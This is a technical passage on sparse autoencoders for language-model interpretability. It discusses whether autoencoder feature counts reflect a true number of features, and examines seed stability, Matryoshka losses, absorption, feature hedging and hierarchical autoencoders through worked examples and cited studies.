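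Even so, recurrence is informative. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents collapsed, although many latents still received high interpretability scores. In the trained model, removing stable latents damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones, a ratio chosen because unstable latents fire less often. Recurrence is therefore a reasonable requirement for counting a latent as a feature, but it can't show that two recurring latents are different features.

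### Comparing dictionaries of different sizes

All this assumes there is a right number of features to find. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether autoencoders find what they call canonical units, meaning features that form a unique and complete list and do not break down into simpler ones. They trained eight autoencoders, with widths from 768 to 98,304, on layer 8 of GPT-2.

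The first method, stitching, inserts a latent from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. If the reconstruction improves, the latent adds information that the smaller dictionary lacked and is called novel. If the reconstruction gets worse, the latent duplicates information already in the smaller dictionary and should replace similar latents there. A cosine similarity of 0.7 with the nearest latent in the smaller dictionary separated the two cases fairly well, so it was used as a shortcut. For autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B the best threshold was 0.4, so the usual 0.7 is not universal.

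Doubling the width from 768 to 1,536 produced 657 novel latents by this rule, or 43% of the larger dictionary. One latent was for the phrase "make sure", and its nearest neighbour in the smaller dictionary had a cosine of only about 0.3. Retraining alone can't explain this many, since 94% of latents had a match when both dictionaries were the same size. (That match rate is much higher than the overlap Paulo and Belrose reported, but their main dictionaries were TopK and mostly wider.) Adding the 657 novel latents to the smaller dictionary's 768 gives 1,425 distinct latents and a growth exponent of 0.89. If only about one third of the latents were novel after a doubling, as Bussmann and colleagues reported, the exponent would still be 0.74. Splitting therefore explains some of the growth in a count, but much of it comes from directions that the smaller dictionary missed.

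Some of the larger dictionary's other latents resembled several latents in the smaller one, which suggested that they were combinations of those latents. Leask and colleagues investigated this by training a second autoencoder, a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 decoder directions of one of their dictionaries. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents and used about four of them to describe each direction. It split the latent for Albert Einstein into latents for science, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with E. To test these decompositions, they gave a language model the descriptions of a latent's parts and asked which of five latents the parts belonged to. The model chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing.

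The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, so the Einstein latent may also have a component that the parts leave out. Like any other sparse autoencoder, a meta-SAE is also trained to find short descriptions, which need not be the ones the network uses. Stitching seems to me the stronger result because it measures lost information directly. Leask and colleagues conclude that no single width gives a unique and complete dictionary of atomic features, and they say they are uncertain whether canonical units exist at all. Their evidence is about what autoencoders find, so a network could still have a definite number of features even if no autoencoder ever listed them correctly.

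### Subspaces and continuous features

In some cases the network may not have separate directions to count. Gerasimov and colleagues found that their unstable latents rarely recurred individually but occupied much the same region of activation space in every run. These latents effectively spanned about 59–65% of the layer's 768 dimensions, compared with 80–81% for equally large sets of stable latents. The main directions spanned by the unstable latents in one dictionary also accounted well for the unstable latents in the others. Different runs apparently produced different sets of latents for the same subspace.

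They reproduced this with 100 artificial features in 32 dimensions. Eighty could point in any direction, while the other 20 all lay in one plane, and each input combined eight features. Autoencoders recovered the 80 almost perfectly from every seed, but the latents for the plane recurred only about a quarter of the time and matched the true features poorly. The true count was 100 by construction, but counting only latents that recurred across seeds would have missed many of the features in the plane. They note that this mechanism need not explain every unstable latent in a language model.

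A continuous feature makes the difficulty worse. Leask and colleagues cite work by Engels and colleagues in which a group of GPT-2 latents reconstructs the days of the week as points around a circle. Researchers call such a curve, or a surface of more dimensions, a manifold. Suppose that a network represents the time of year as a position on a circle, and that an autoencoder can use only one latent per input. With 8 latents spaced evenly around the circle, the average squared error is 5.0% of the squared length of the vector, falling to 1.3% with 16 latents and 0.3% with 32. Adding latents always reduces the error, so the count can grow in proportion to width even though the network has one circular variable. If two latents could be active at once, three directions would reconstruct the whole circle exactly, so the larger dictionary's advantage again comes from sparsity.

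Changing the seed would not reveal this tiling. Another run might rotate the whole set of latents, but with at least four evenly spaced latents, each would still lie within 45 degrees of one in the other run and count as a match. A growth exponent near 1 for seed-stable latents, as on GPT-2's layer 7, is therefore compatible with either the tiling of continuous features or a network that has very many rare features. On manifolds with more dimensions, matching sets require many more latents, and runs can differ more visibly. Gerasimov and colleagues cite an argument by Bhalla and colleagues that multidimensional concepts have several equally valid sets of latents, in which case disagreement between seeds is to be expected.

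### The case for a true count

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that there may be one right list of features after all. They assume that a model represents an input $x$ by the vector

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{M} z_i(x)\,a_i,$$

where each $a_i$ is the direction of one feature and $z_i(x) \geq 0$ is its strength. $M$ is the dictionary size. At most $K$ features are active on any input, and $K$ is the description length. The directions must also be distinct enough that no two different combinations of up to $K$ features give the same vector. The formal condition is that, for some fixed $\gamma > 0$, $\|Av\| \geq \gamma\|v\|$ for every $v$ with at most $2K$ nonzero entries, where $A$ is the matrix of directions.

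Their uniqueness theorem also requires the features to be rich: every set of $K$ features must occur together on some inputs, with strengths that vary freely enough that they don't all lie in a finite number of lower-dimensional subspaces. Under these conditions, no dictionary that reproduces $f$ exactly can have a description length below $K$, and any exact dictionary with fewer than $M$ directions has a description length of at least $2K$. An exact dictionary with size $M$ and description length $K$ must be the original one, apart from the order of its entries. The theorem allows larger dictionaries with redundant directions, so the true count is the smallest size of an exact dictionary that uses fewer than $2K$ features on every input.

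Richness is a demanding condition, and the examples of composition and absorption both violate it. With three colours and four shapes, an autoencoder can use one latent for "red triangle" because red always has the same strength relative to triangle, and no input has two colours. If the strengths varied independently, red triangles would fill part of a plane, and a single direction could not describe them. In a hierarchy, the child never occurs without its parent, so some sets of features never occur and the theorem does not apply. Peng and colleagues point out that the directions are then no longer unique, because part of the parent direction can shift between the two latents without changing the reconstruction, as happens in absorption.

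Peng and colleagues rule out absorption by allowing the child feature to be stronger than the parent. An absorbed parent latent would then need a negative value on some inputs, which an autoencoder's latents cannot take. In Chanin and colleagues' simplest experiments, the two features had the same strength. Whether absorption can persist in an exact dictionary therefore depends on how the strengths of related features vary in real networks, but the number of latents is the same either way.

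### What the atomic theory predicts

Autoencoder counts can grow with dictionary width even if a true count exists. Peng and colleagues prove that a dictionary with $m < M$ latents, trained with the right sparsity on suitably varied data, recovers the most common features first. It is certain to recover any feature whose frequency exceeds a constant times the combined frequency of all features beyond the $m$ most common. If frequencies fall off as a power law with exponent $\alpha > 1$, the number of features guaranteed to be recovered grows at least as fast as $m^{1-1/\alpha}$, or $m^{0.5}$ for $\alpha = 2$. In their simulations, autoencoders recovered many more features than this guarantee requires. Growth with width is therefore poor evidence against a true count, because the dictionary may simply still be too small.

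Under the theory, but not the pessimistic view, common features should persist in every larger dictionary, and a parent latent that disappears through splitting should eventually return. Peng and colleagues tested this with autoencoders of 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. Among the 4,096 latents of one dictionary for Google's gemini-embedding-2, 72.6% had a match in every larger dictionary. For llama-embed-nemotron-8b, it was 69.4%. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26–59% of their directions. PCA directions mostly had no match, and the share that did never exceeded 15%.

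Peng and colleagues also found a general latent that covered fewer words in a mid-sized dictionary but recovered in a larger one. In the smallest dictionary, one latent fired on nearly all the words starting with "a" that they tested. At 2,048 latents, the corresponding latent fired on only 24% of words starting with "ab" and 34% of those starting with "ap", which had latents of their own. At 131,072 latents, a general latent for "a" fired on 95% and 93% of them, alongside separate latents for the two-letter beginnings. Wider dictionaries therefore don't always become more fragmented. However, the larger dictionaries also had more active latents per input, and the dip disappeared when the smaller dictionaries had the same number of active latents. Peng and colleagues conclude that overly tight sparsity may be the main cause of splitting.

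That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the results for seeds, where allowing more active latents reduced agreement. Both could be true if 32 active latents is too few for the embedding models and 80 is too many for GPT-2, but nobody knows the right $K$ for either. The embedding results may also not apply to the residual stream of a language model, which Peng and colleagues suggest as a natural next test.

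It is also unclear how much superposition the persistent latents imply. For the Gemini model, 72.6% of 4,096 latents persisted, or about 2,970 directions, slightly fewer than the model's 3,072 dimensions. Matching latents in the two models' widest dictionaries by when they fire gives stronger evidence of superposition. About 11,000 latents had a correlation of at least 0.7 with a partner in the other model, well above the models' 3,072 and 4,096 dimensions. But some of these matches could arise because autoencoders split similar data in similar ways.

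Peng and colleagues also respond to the manifold objection, showing that separate features with correlated strengths can produce a curved set of activations, and that small groups of latents can recover such curves for dates and colours. A circle in the activations therefore does not prove that the network has one continuous variable rather than several atomic features. But they do not estimate $M$ for either model, and they use latents from the widest dictionary they trained as stand-ins for atoms.

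### Why storage limits do not supply the number

*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) shows that the number of features a layer can store depends on how the network reads them as well as on the layer's size. Linear representation means only that the activation vector is a weighted sum of feature directions. Linear accessibility also requires that a linear probe can read each feature to within a small error. If at most $k$ of $m$ features are active and any method of reading is allowed, a number of dimensions proportional to $k\log(m/k)$ is enough. With linear probes, about $k^2\log m$ dimensions are enough, and the requirement can't be much lower, because the paper proves a lower bound proportional to $(k^2/\log k)\log(m/k)$.

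The square comes from interference. To keep the total interference from $k$ active features below an error $\varepsilon$ in the worst case, each feature's contribution must stay below about $\varepsilon/k$. Garg and colleagues show that adding a threshold after the probe, as in the encoder of a standard autoencoder, does not substantially change the limit. They also show that two features with strongly overlapping directions can still be read perfectly if each feature's probe is perpendicular to the other feature's direction. Overlap between decoder directions therefore does not directly measure interference.

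The number of features that fit grows exponentially with $d/k^2$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions and $k$ is the number of active features. The limit is useless as an estimate because a small uncertainty about sparsity or the permitted error changes it by many orders of magnitude. With $d = 4{,}096$ and the formula's unknown constant set to 1, a layer has room for about 28,000 features if 20 are active, and about $6 \times 10^{17}$ if 10 are active. Shi and colleagues therefore define the degree of superposition only relative to a class of decoders, a distribution of feature values and a permitted error. Even with all three fixed, the limit is the number of features a layer could hold, and the trained layer may hold only a tiny fraction of that number.

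## How Matryoshka autoencoders limit absorption and splitting

A feature count depends on what the dictionary's training rewards. Chanin and colleagues proved that a standard autoencoder's dictionary reconstructs the input equally well with absorption, so the reconstruction loss does not favor keeping a general latent intact. A Matryoshka autoencoder changes this loss so that the first few latents must reconstruct every input on their own, then a larger set that includes them must do the same, and so on up to the whole dictionary. A general latent in the smallest set has to fire on all its cases, because that set lacks the specific latents that could take some of them over.

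### The nested loss

Bussmann and colleagues adapted the idea from Matryoshka representation learning, a method by Kusupati and colleagues for training vectors whose first entries already form a usable shorter vector. Let $\mathcal{P}$ be the set of prefix sizes, the largest of which is the dictionary width $M$. Apart from an auxiliary term that revives dead latents, the loss for an input $x$ is

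$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{P}} \Big\| x - b_{\mathrm{dec}} - \sum_{i=1}^{m} z_i\, d_i \Big\|_2^2$$

A standard autoencoder has only the term for $m = M$. In the version for language models, each training step has four parts:

1. The encoder gives every latent a value, once for the whole dictionary.
2. BatchTopK keeps the largest values and sets the rest to zero. For a batch of $B$ inputs and a target L0 of $K$, it keeps $B \times K$ values in total, so some inputs get more active latents than others.
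3. The decoder starts from $b_{\mathrm{dec}}$ and adds the latents' contributions one group at a time. At the end of each prefix, the program records the squared error that remains.
4. The optimiser adjusts the weights to reduce the sum of these errors.

Training with five prefixes took about 50% longer than training a standard autoencoder. After training, a fixed threshold replaces BatchTopK, so whether a latent fires no longer depends on the other latents. Any prefix can therefore be used as a smaller autoencoder.

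For a dictionary of 65,536 latents, Bussmann and colleagues used prefixes of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. Each of the first 2,048 latents contributes to all five reconstructions, while each of the last 34,816 contributes only to the full one. A latent near the front reduces the loss more if it is useful on many inputs, which encourages general features to form there without a rule assigning them.

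The experimenter can fix the prefix lengths before training or draw new ones at every step from a distribution that favours short prefixes, always including the full dictionary. Noa Nabeshima independently developed the random version. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda suggest in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka SAEs* (2024) that random prefixes may prevent absorption between latents that fixed prefixes would group together. The two versions later gave similar results on Gemma-2-2B, with fixed prefixes slightly better on some measures.

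BatchTopK sets one sparsity limit for the whole dictionary and none for the individual prefixes. In an autoencoder with 36,864 latents and an L0 of 32, Bussmann, Leask and Nanda found that about 22 of the 32 active latents came from the first 2,304. On average, latents in that group therefore fired about 33 times as often as the others. Any count that weights latents by how often they fire would give this group about two-thirds of the weight, even if every other latent were live. By contrast, the autoencoders in Gemma Scope 2, Google's collection for its Gemma 3 models, combine JumpReLU with the Matryoshka loss and have a separate sparsity weight for each prefix, according to *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026).

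The auxiliary term affects the number of live latents. It normally trains dead latents to reduce the full dictionary's reconstruction error. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a set of tests on synthetic data, points out that a dead latent in the first prefix could instead help reduce that prefix's much larger error. Its Matryoshka autoencoders have prefixes of 128, 512, 2,048 and 4,096 latents, with a separate auxiliary term for each. They performed better than autoencoders with the usual term, especially at low L0.

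### One input with a parent and a child

Suppose the input is $x = f_0 + f_1$, where the parent's direction $f_0$ and the child's direction $f_1$ are perpendicular unit vectors. The dictionary has two latents, and the inner prefix contains only the first. In the faithful code, the first latent contributes $f_0$ and the second contributes $f_1$. In the absorbed code, the first latent is inactive and the second contributes $f_0 + f_1$.

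| Code | Active latents | Inner error | Full error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful: both latents fire | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Absorbed: only the combined latent fires | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Faithful dictionary, but only the parent latent fires | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

If the parent latent is inactive, the inner prefix reconstructs nothing, and its error is the squared length of $x$, which is 2. If the parent latent is active, only $f_1$ is missing and the error is 1. A standard autoencoder's loss includes only the full error, which is 0 for both the faithful and the absorbed code when two latents can be active. The nested loss also includes the prefix error, so it is lower for the faithful code. When only one latent can be active, however, the faithful dictionary has to leave out the child, so the nested loss is 2 for both dictionaries and no longer protects against absorption.

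In a real autoencoder, absorption can free an active latent for use on another feature. If this reduces the full error by $g$, absorption lowers the loss of a standard autoencoder whenever $g$ is above 0, but in this Matryoshka example only when $g$ is above 1. An extra active latent reduces the error more when few are allowed, so the protection against absorption should be weakest at low L0.

The original sparsity penalty can also override the protection. If the penalty is applied at every prefix with weight $\lambda$, and the latents take the values above, the loss is $1 + 3\lambda$ for the faithful code and $2 + 1.41\lambda$ for the absorbed code. The faithful code has the lower loss only when $\lambda$ is below about 0.63.

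A parent latent's protection from absorption also depends on where the parent and child are in the dictionary. Each prefix that contains the parent but not the child adds 1 to the loss from absorption. With five prefixes, the added loss is 4 if the parent is in the first group and the child is in the last, and zero if both are in the same group. Random prefixes avoid these fixed boundaries, but they seldom separate adjacent latents.

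The nested loss can even encourage absorption when the child latent comes before the parent latent. A prefix that contains the child latent but not the parent latent has a lower error if the child latent also writes the parent direction. Although a child can't be more common than its parent, it can be stronger. Suppose the parent occurs in 25% of inputs with strength 1, and the child in 10% with strength 3. A single latent along $f_0 + 3f_1$ then accounts for about four times as much of the inputs' squared length as one along $f_0$, so a one-latent prefix would have a lower loss with the combination than with the parent.

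### The tree-structured toy model

Bussmann and colleagues tested the method on artificial data with a known tree of 20 features in 20 dimensions. Each feature had its own direction and could occur only when its parent did, with a fixed probability for each link. An input had about 1.2 active features on average. They trained a standard and a Matryoshka autoencoder, each with 20 latents and a ReLU encoder. The Matryoshka version used ten random prefixes per batch, and its training program adjusted the sparsity penalty so that the average number of active latents matched the true average number of active features.

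In the standard autoencoder, parent latents stopped firing when a child feature was present, and parent and child latents had high cosine similarity. In the Matryoshka autoencoder, parent latents kept firing, and each latent matched one true feature, apart from small overlaps with others. This is good evidence that nesting can prevent absorption when the hierarchy is clean. But both autoencoders had exactly as many latents as there were true features, so the experiment provides no evidence about the feature count and did not test what surplus latents would do.

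*From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) tested a harder version of a similar tree, in which features on the same level had overlapping directions while features on different levels stayed perpendicular. None of the existing designs tested, including the Matryoshka autoencoder, faithfully reproduced this pattern of overlaps. The paper's own design did better; it selects latents one at a time and subtracts each one's contribution before choosing the next. So even a dictionary with the right number of latents could give the wrong overlaps, which matters for any estimate of superposition based on those overlaps.

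The advantage also disappeared in a test on networks trained to play chess and Othello, where the state of the board provides known features. Bussmann and colleagues found no significant difference between Matryoshka autoencoders and other designs in recovering these features or reconstructing the board. Matryoshka autoencoders were slightly worse at an L0 above about 150, and the researchers suggest this is because such an L0 is large relative to the chess network's 512 dimensions.

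### What the loss leaves free

Protecting a general latent does not remove the specific ones. In the earlier punctuation example, a standard dictionary had three specific latents and no general one. A Matryoshka dictionary can keep a general punctuation latent in an inner prefix and add the three specific latents later, raising the count to four. If the network uses only the general variable, the correct count is one, so four is a larger error than three. Similarly, in the small model trained on children's stories, the Matryoshka dictionary kept its general latent for female words but still had separate latents for "Lily" and "Sue".

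Nesting also does little to stop latents in the last group from absorbing, splitting or combining features among themselves. These latents appear in only one reconstruction, as in a standard autoencoder, and no prefix separates them from one another. With the prefixes that Bussmann and colleagues used, the last group contains 53% of the dictionary.

Whether Matryoshka training discourages composition depends on which group the features fall into. In the earlier example with three colours and four shapes, if the seven individual latents fit into an inner prefix and two can be active at once, the faithful code has no error at either level, whereas a "red triangle" latent outside the prefix would leave an inner error of 2. If all these features are rare enough to end up in the last group, the inner prefixes lack both kinds of latent, so composition adds no extra error. *Attribution-Guided Distillation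 of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also concludes that Matryoshka training does not fully resolve these distortions, and proposes a further method to reduce redundancy.

Nesting protects general latents but does not by itself cap the number of live latents. The experimenter still chooses the total width, and the loss does not penalize extra live latents as such, so a larger dictionary can have more of them even if every general latent stays intact.

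The prefix sizes must also be chosen, and Bussmann, Leask and Nanda call this choice somewhat arbitrary. In tests on Gemma-2-2B, Bussmann and colleagues found that using three prefixes instead of five made the results more like a standard autoencoder's. Using ten reduced absorption slightly more than using five, but the reconstructions preserved the language model's predictions much less well.

The choice of prefix sizes affects what a growth exponent means. Under the usual rule, the first prefix is 1/32 of the dictionary, which gives 128 latents at a width of 4,096 and 2,048 at a width of 65,536, so comparing counts at these widths also means changing the inner prefixes. Enlarging only the last group would be a different test, in which a growing share of the latents has no protection from one another. Counting the live latents in successive prefixes of one trained dictionary doesn't avoid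 the problem, because the count can't exceed the prefix size $m$, and if most latents are live, it will follow $m$ almost by construction.

### Feature hedging

The inner prefixes are small autoencoders, which have their own distortion, called feature hedging. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) showed in *Feature Hedging* that an autoencoder with too few latents mixes correlated features into the latents it has. This mixing lowers the reconstruction error because representing several features imperfectly can be better than representing one perfectly and ignoring the rest.

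Suppose an inner prefix has one latent for a parent $f_0$ with three children, each present in 15% of the inputs that contain the parent. All four directions are perpendicular and have length 1. If the latent has the same value whenever the parent is present, it must write the same vector every time. The vector with the lowest average squared error is the average input:

$$f_0 + 0.15\,(f_1 + f_2 + f_3)$$

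Its cosine similarity with the true parent direction is $1/\sqrt{1 + 3 \times 0.15^2} \approx 0.97$. The average error is 0.38, compared with 0.45 for a latent that writes only $f_0$, so training favours the slightly wrong direction.

For perpendicular children of length 1 with conditional probabilities $p_i$, the cosine is $1/\sqrt{1 + \sum_i p_i^2}$. A few common children distort the parent more than many rare ones. The cosine is 0.87 for three children with a probability of one third each, and above 0.999 for a thousand children with a probability of 0.001 each. This kind of hedging might therefore have little effect on a latent for a first letter, whose children are thousands of individual words.

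Hedging in an inner prefix also affects the latents outside it. On an input with the parent and only the first child, the later latents must add $0.85f_1 - 0.15f_2 - 0.15f_3$ to make the full reconstruction exact. If each child latent learns such a correction, the number of latents is still right, but any two child latents have a cosine similarity of about −0.30, even though the true features do not overlap. A measure based on each latent's highest cosine similarity would miss these negative overlaps.

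Chanin and colleagues first studied hedging in autoencoders with a single latent and two perpendicular features. When the second feature was a child of the first, present in 20% of the inputs that contained its parent, the latent mixed in the child's direction at about a quarter of the parent's weight. Averaging as above gives 0.20, but the latent's value can also rise when the child is present. If the encoder and decoder share a direction and there is no bias, the best weight is about 0.24, close to what they found.

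Hedging can occur without a hierarchy. When the second feature was only more likely in the presence of the first, the single latent still mixed the two unless the sparsity penalty was high. When the second feature was less likely, the latent learned a negative component of it, and a higher penalty did not help. In both cases, autoencoders with two latents recovered both features perfectly, so the correlation caused hedging only when there were too few latents.

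Chanin and colleagues looked for hedging in language models by adding 64 latents to a trained autoencoder and continuing training. They also continued training a copy without the new latents. If an old latent had been representing a feature that now has its own latent, it should lose part of that feature's direction. They measured how far the old decoder directions had moved along the new ones, and subtracted the movement along random directions. In their analysis, absorption changes the parent latent's encoder but not its decoder, so movement in the decoder is evidence of hedging.

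Tests on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B covered widths from 128 to 65,536. Hedging was much more common in autoencoders with 4,096 latents or fewer, but all of the autoencoders showed some. In one case, a single latent added to a dictionary of 8,192 came to represent links to style sheets in web pages. The existing latent that lost the most of the new latent's direction represented the `rel` attribute, which web pages use mainly for such links.

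The first prefix in the 65,536-latent Matryoshka dictionary has 2,048 latents, well within the range where hedging was common. These latents are also used in the larger prefixes, so the result for a separate autoencoder of that size doesn't apply directly. But the inner loss still pushes them toward hedging, and using smaller inner prefixes to separate more parents from their children would make the hedging worse.

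### Balancing the prefixes

Absorption and hedging have opposite effects on a parent latent's encoder. Absorption adds a negative amount of each child's direction, which silences the latent when the child is present, and hedging adds a positive amount. Chanin and colleagues proposed to balance them by giving each prefix a weight $\beta_m$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{P}} \beta_m\left(\|x - \hat{x}_m\|_2^2 + \lambda S_m\right) + \alpha\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{aux}}$$

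Here $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents, $S_m$ is their sparsity penalty, and $\alpha$ is the weight of the auxiliary term. $S_m$ is zero for BatchTopK, which needs no sparsity penalty. The loss is the usual Matryoshka loss if every $\beta_m$ is 1, and the standard loss if only the full dictionary has a nonzero weight.

They tested this on four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions. The parent was present in 25% of inputs, and each of its three children was present in 15% of those inputs. The autoencoder had four latents and an inner prefix of one latent, whose error was weighted by $\beta$. At $\beta = 0$, the parent latent showed absorption. When they trained the autoencoder only on the inner error, which corresponds to an infinite $\beta$, the parent latent showed hedging. At $\beta = 0.25$, the two effects roughly cancelled, and the dictionary was almost perfect.

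Chanin and colleagues started training from the correct dictionary, so their test shows whether the loss pulls the latents away from the true features, not whether training would find them. They could also choose $\beta$ by comparing the result with the true features, which are unknown in a language model. Even then, a single value of $\beta$ may not be enough. When they changed the children's probabilities to 0.02, 0.2 and 0.5, the best value was about 0.17, but the parent latent still contained slightly too much of the most common child and showed slight absorption of the rarest.

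For Gemma-2-2B, they used five prefixes and set each smaller prefix's loss weight to a fixed multiple of the next larger one's. A multiple of about 0.75, which gives the innermost prefix a weight of about 0.32, produced better results than the usual Matryoshka loss and the standard loss on several measures, including splitting, and absorption stayed low. One test of how well the latents separate correlated concepts gave better results at higher multiples, and they could not explain why.

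Bussmann and colleagues had tried two variants whose results fit this account. The first weighted each prefix by the number of latents it adds, which preserved the language model's predictions better but gave more absorption. The second kept the larger reconstructions from influencing the earlier latents, much like the infinite $\beta$ in the toy example. It reduced absorption at low L0 but did worse on several other tests. Hedging is a plausible cause of the worse results, although they did not measure it.

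The weights make Matryoshka autoencoders more useful as a control because they allow a gradual change from the standard loss to the nested one. If a count stays the same across this range at a fixed width and L0, absorption in the general latents is unlikely to be causing it. If the count changes, the cause could be reduced absorption or increased hedging.

### When child latents stop paying

Nesting may also make child latents disappear. Zhang and colleagues examine this with their model of a family of features that share a direction. In a standard autoencoder, one shared latent gives a lower loss than separate child latents when the penalty $\lambda$ for each active latent exceeds $\alpha^2 k/(k-1)$, where $\alpha$ is the size of each child's distinctive part and $k$ is the number of active children.

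In the Matryoshka case, they assume that the innermost prefix has already fixed one latent to the shared direction. The only remaining choice for each active child is whether to add a latent for its distinctive part. That latent adds a penalty of $\lambda$ and reduces the squared error by $\alpha^2$, so it lowers the total loss only if $\lambda < \alpha^2$. This threshold is always lower than the standard one.

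With $\alpha^2 = 0.5$, $k = 2$ and $\lambda = 0.7$, the standard threshold is 1.0. Two separate child latents incur a penalty of $2 \times 0.7 = 1.4$ and leave no error, while one shared latent incurs a penalty of 0.7 and leaves an error of 1.0, for a total loss of 1.7. The child latents therefore give the lower loss under the standard objective. In the Matryoshka dictionary, the shared latent already fires, again with a total loss of 1.7. Adding one child's distinctive part would raise the loss to 1.9, and adding both to 2.1, so neither fires.

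The two thresholds are almost the same when many children are active, at 0.56 and 0.5 for $k = 10$. They differ most when only one child is active at a time, as with individual words that share a first letter. Collapsing the family then never benefits a standard autoencoder, but the Matryoshka threshold is still $\alpha^2$. In the extreme case, the child latents never fire and the family contributes one live latent.

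Zhang and colleagues present the Matryoshka threshold as a heuristic that depends on the innermost latent pointing exactly along the shared direction. Their model does not guarantee this, because the average input also contains a little of each child's distinctive direction, the kind of mixture that hedging produces. The calculation also penalizes each active latent, whereas BatchTopK limits the number of active latents, and the two are not equivalent. They report that tests on synthetic data confirmed the downward shift, but $\alpha^2$ is not a reliable prediction for a language model.

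Zhang and colleagues call this collapse "absorption". Bussmann and colleagues measured gaps in a general latent's firing when they reported that Matryoshka autoencoders reduce absorption, so the results are compatible. A Matryoshka autoencoder could close those gaps and still lose more child latents than a standard one, which would lower the feature count even if the network represents every child.

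## Autoencoders with an explicit parent and child structure

A Matryoshka autoencoder does not record which latents are children of which, so researchers have to work this out afterwards. Hierarchical autoencoders build these relations into the architecture, usually by letting a child latent fire only when its parent does. This rule removes the incentive for absorption between a parent and its children, because silencing the parent would silence the child too. It also complicates counting, because the same dictionary has one total for parents and another for all latents.

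### A small autoencoder for each parent

*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (Muchane, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) bases its design on work by Park and colleagues on how language models represent categories. In that account, a category such as "dog" has its own direction and a small subspace in which each breed is a point. The vector for "corgi" is the "dog" direction plus a vector for what distinguishes corgis from other dogs.

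The design has a TopK autoencoder at the top, which keeps 32 latents per input. Each of its latents has a small autoencoder attached, called an expert, which runs only if that latent is among the 32. An expert works in four steps:

1. A matrix $V_j$ maps the activation vector down to a space of 4 or 8 dimensions.
2. The expert's encoder gives each of its child latents a value and keeps only the largest.
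3. The expert's decoder turns that value into a vector in the small space.
4. A matrix $U_j$ maps the vector back to the full activation space, where it adds to the parent's contribution.

If $c_j$ stands for steps 2 and 3, the reconstruction is

$$\hat{x} = \sum_{j \,\in\, \text{top } 32} \big( z_j\, d_j + U_j\, c_j(V_j x) \big)$$

The main loss is the squared error of $\hat{x}$ plus 0.1 times the squared error of the parents' contributions alone. The second term serves the same purpose as the loss on an inner prefix in a Matryoshka autoencoder. Its weight can be low because the firing rule already keeps the parent active, and a low weight should also reduce hedging. One small penalty discourages overlap between the top-level latents, and another discourages total activity.

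Muchane and colleagues trained the design on a billion residual-stream vectors from layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, taken from Wikipedia articles in many languages. Each parent had either 16 children in 4 dimensions or 64 children in 8 dimensions. The largest examples they show have about 16,000 parents with 16 children each, or more than 270,000 latents in total. Some families are easy to recognise. For example, one parent responds to marriage in several languages, and its children respond to divorce, engagement and weddings.

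The baselines were TopK autoencoders, also with 32 active latents. The hierarchical SAE reconstructed the activations better than they did at every size tested. With 64 children per parent, it matched a standard autoencoder that needed four times the computation. It also showed less absorption on the first-letter task, and the absorption rose more slowly with width.

This comparison favours the hierarchical SAE, which can have 32 active children on top of its 32 active parents. More active latents can reduce absorption even without a hierarchy. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* measured how often a parent latent fires when its child does in a TopK autoencoder with about 65,000 latents. That rate rose from 0.41 to 0.91 as L0 increased from 40 to 160. A fair baseline would therefore have about 64 active latents.

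Muchane and colleagues report quality scores but no feature count. Well under 1% of latents stayed silent over a million tokens, so a count of live latents would have nearly equalled the width they chose and added little information. Counting is also difficult because, under the rule in step 2, an expert always selects a child, even when no child has anything to contribute. In one run on the model's output word vectors, a parent latent for "king" had a value of 0.53 on the word "Queen", while its selected child had a value of about −0.001. Whether that child counts as live depends on the threshold for firing.

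*Digging Deeper* (2026) uses a similar architecture but lets each active parent keep several children instead of one, so an expert can describe an input by several properties at once. The designer must also choose how many children each parent keeps.

### Three totals for one dictionary

Suppose that a hierarchical SAE on Gemma-2-2B has 1,000 parents with 16 children each, and that every latent is live. It has 1,000 features if only parents count and 17,000 if all latents do. A third option is to count dimensions. Each expert writes into a subspace of at most 4 dimensions, so the ranks of the 1,000 subspaces add up to as much as 4,000 (or 5,000 with the parents' own directions). The residual stream of Gemma-2-2B has 2,304 dimensions, which gives the following ratios:

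| What one counts | 16 children, rank 4 | Per dimension | 64 children, rank 8 | Per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parents | 1,000 | 0.4 | 1,000 | 0.4 |
| Summed rank of child subspaces | 4,000 | 1.7 | 8,000 | 3.5 |
| All latents | 17,000 | 7.4 | 65,000 | 28.2 |

The same dictionary can therefore suggest no superposition or more than seven features per dimension, depending on whether the count includes the children. The children are features and belong in the count if later layers respond to "corgi" separately from "dog". If they only mark positions within one multidimensional variable, like the time of year in the earlier example, their number depends on how finely the dictionary divides that variable.

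The summed rank overcounts dimensions that subspaces share, although counting dimensions otherwise seems a good compromise. The subspaces must share some dimensions here, because 4,000 dimensions do not fit into 2,304. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) suggests that the sharing could be extensive. Across five domains and four language models, the information about which concept falls under which lay in a largely domain-specific subspace of roughly 150 to 250 dimensions. At 4 dimensions per parent, a domain with more than about 60 parents would exceed that. Counting each shared dimension only once would fix the overcounting, but the total could then never exceed 2,304, so it could not reveal superposition any more than a PCA count can.

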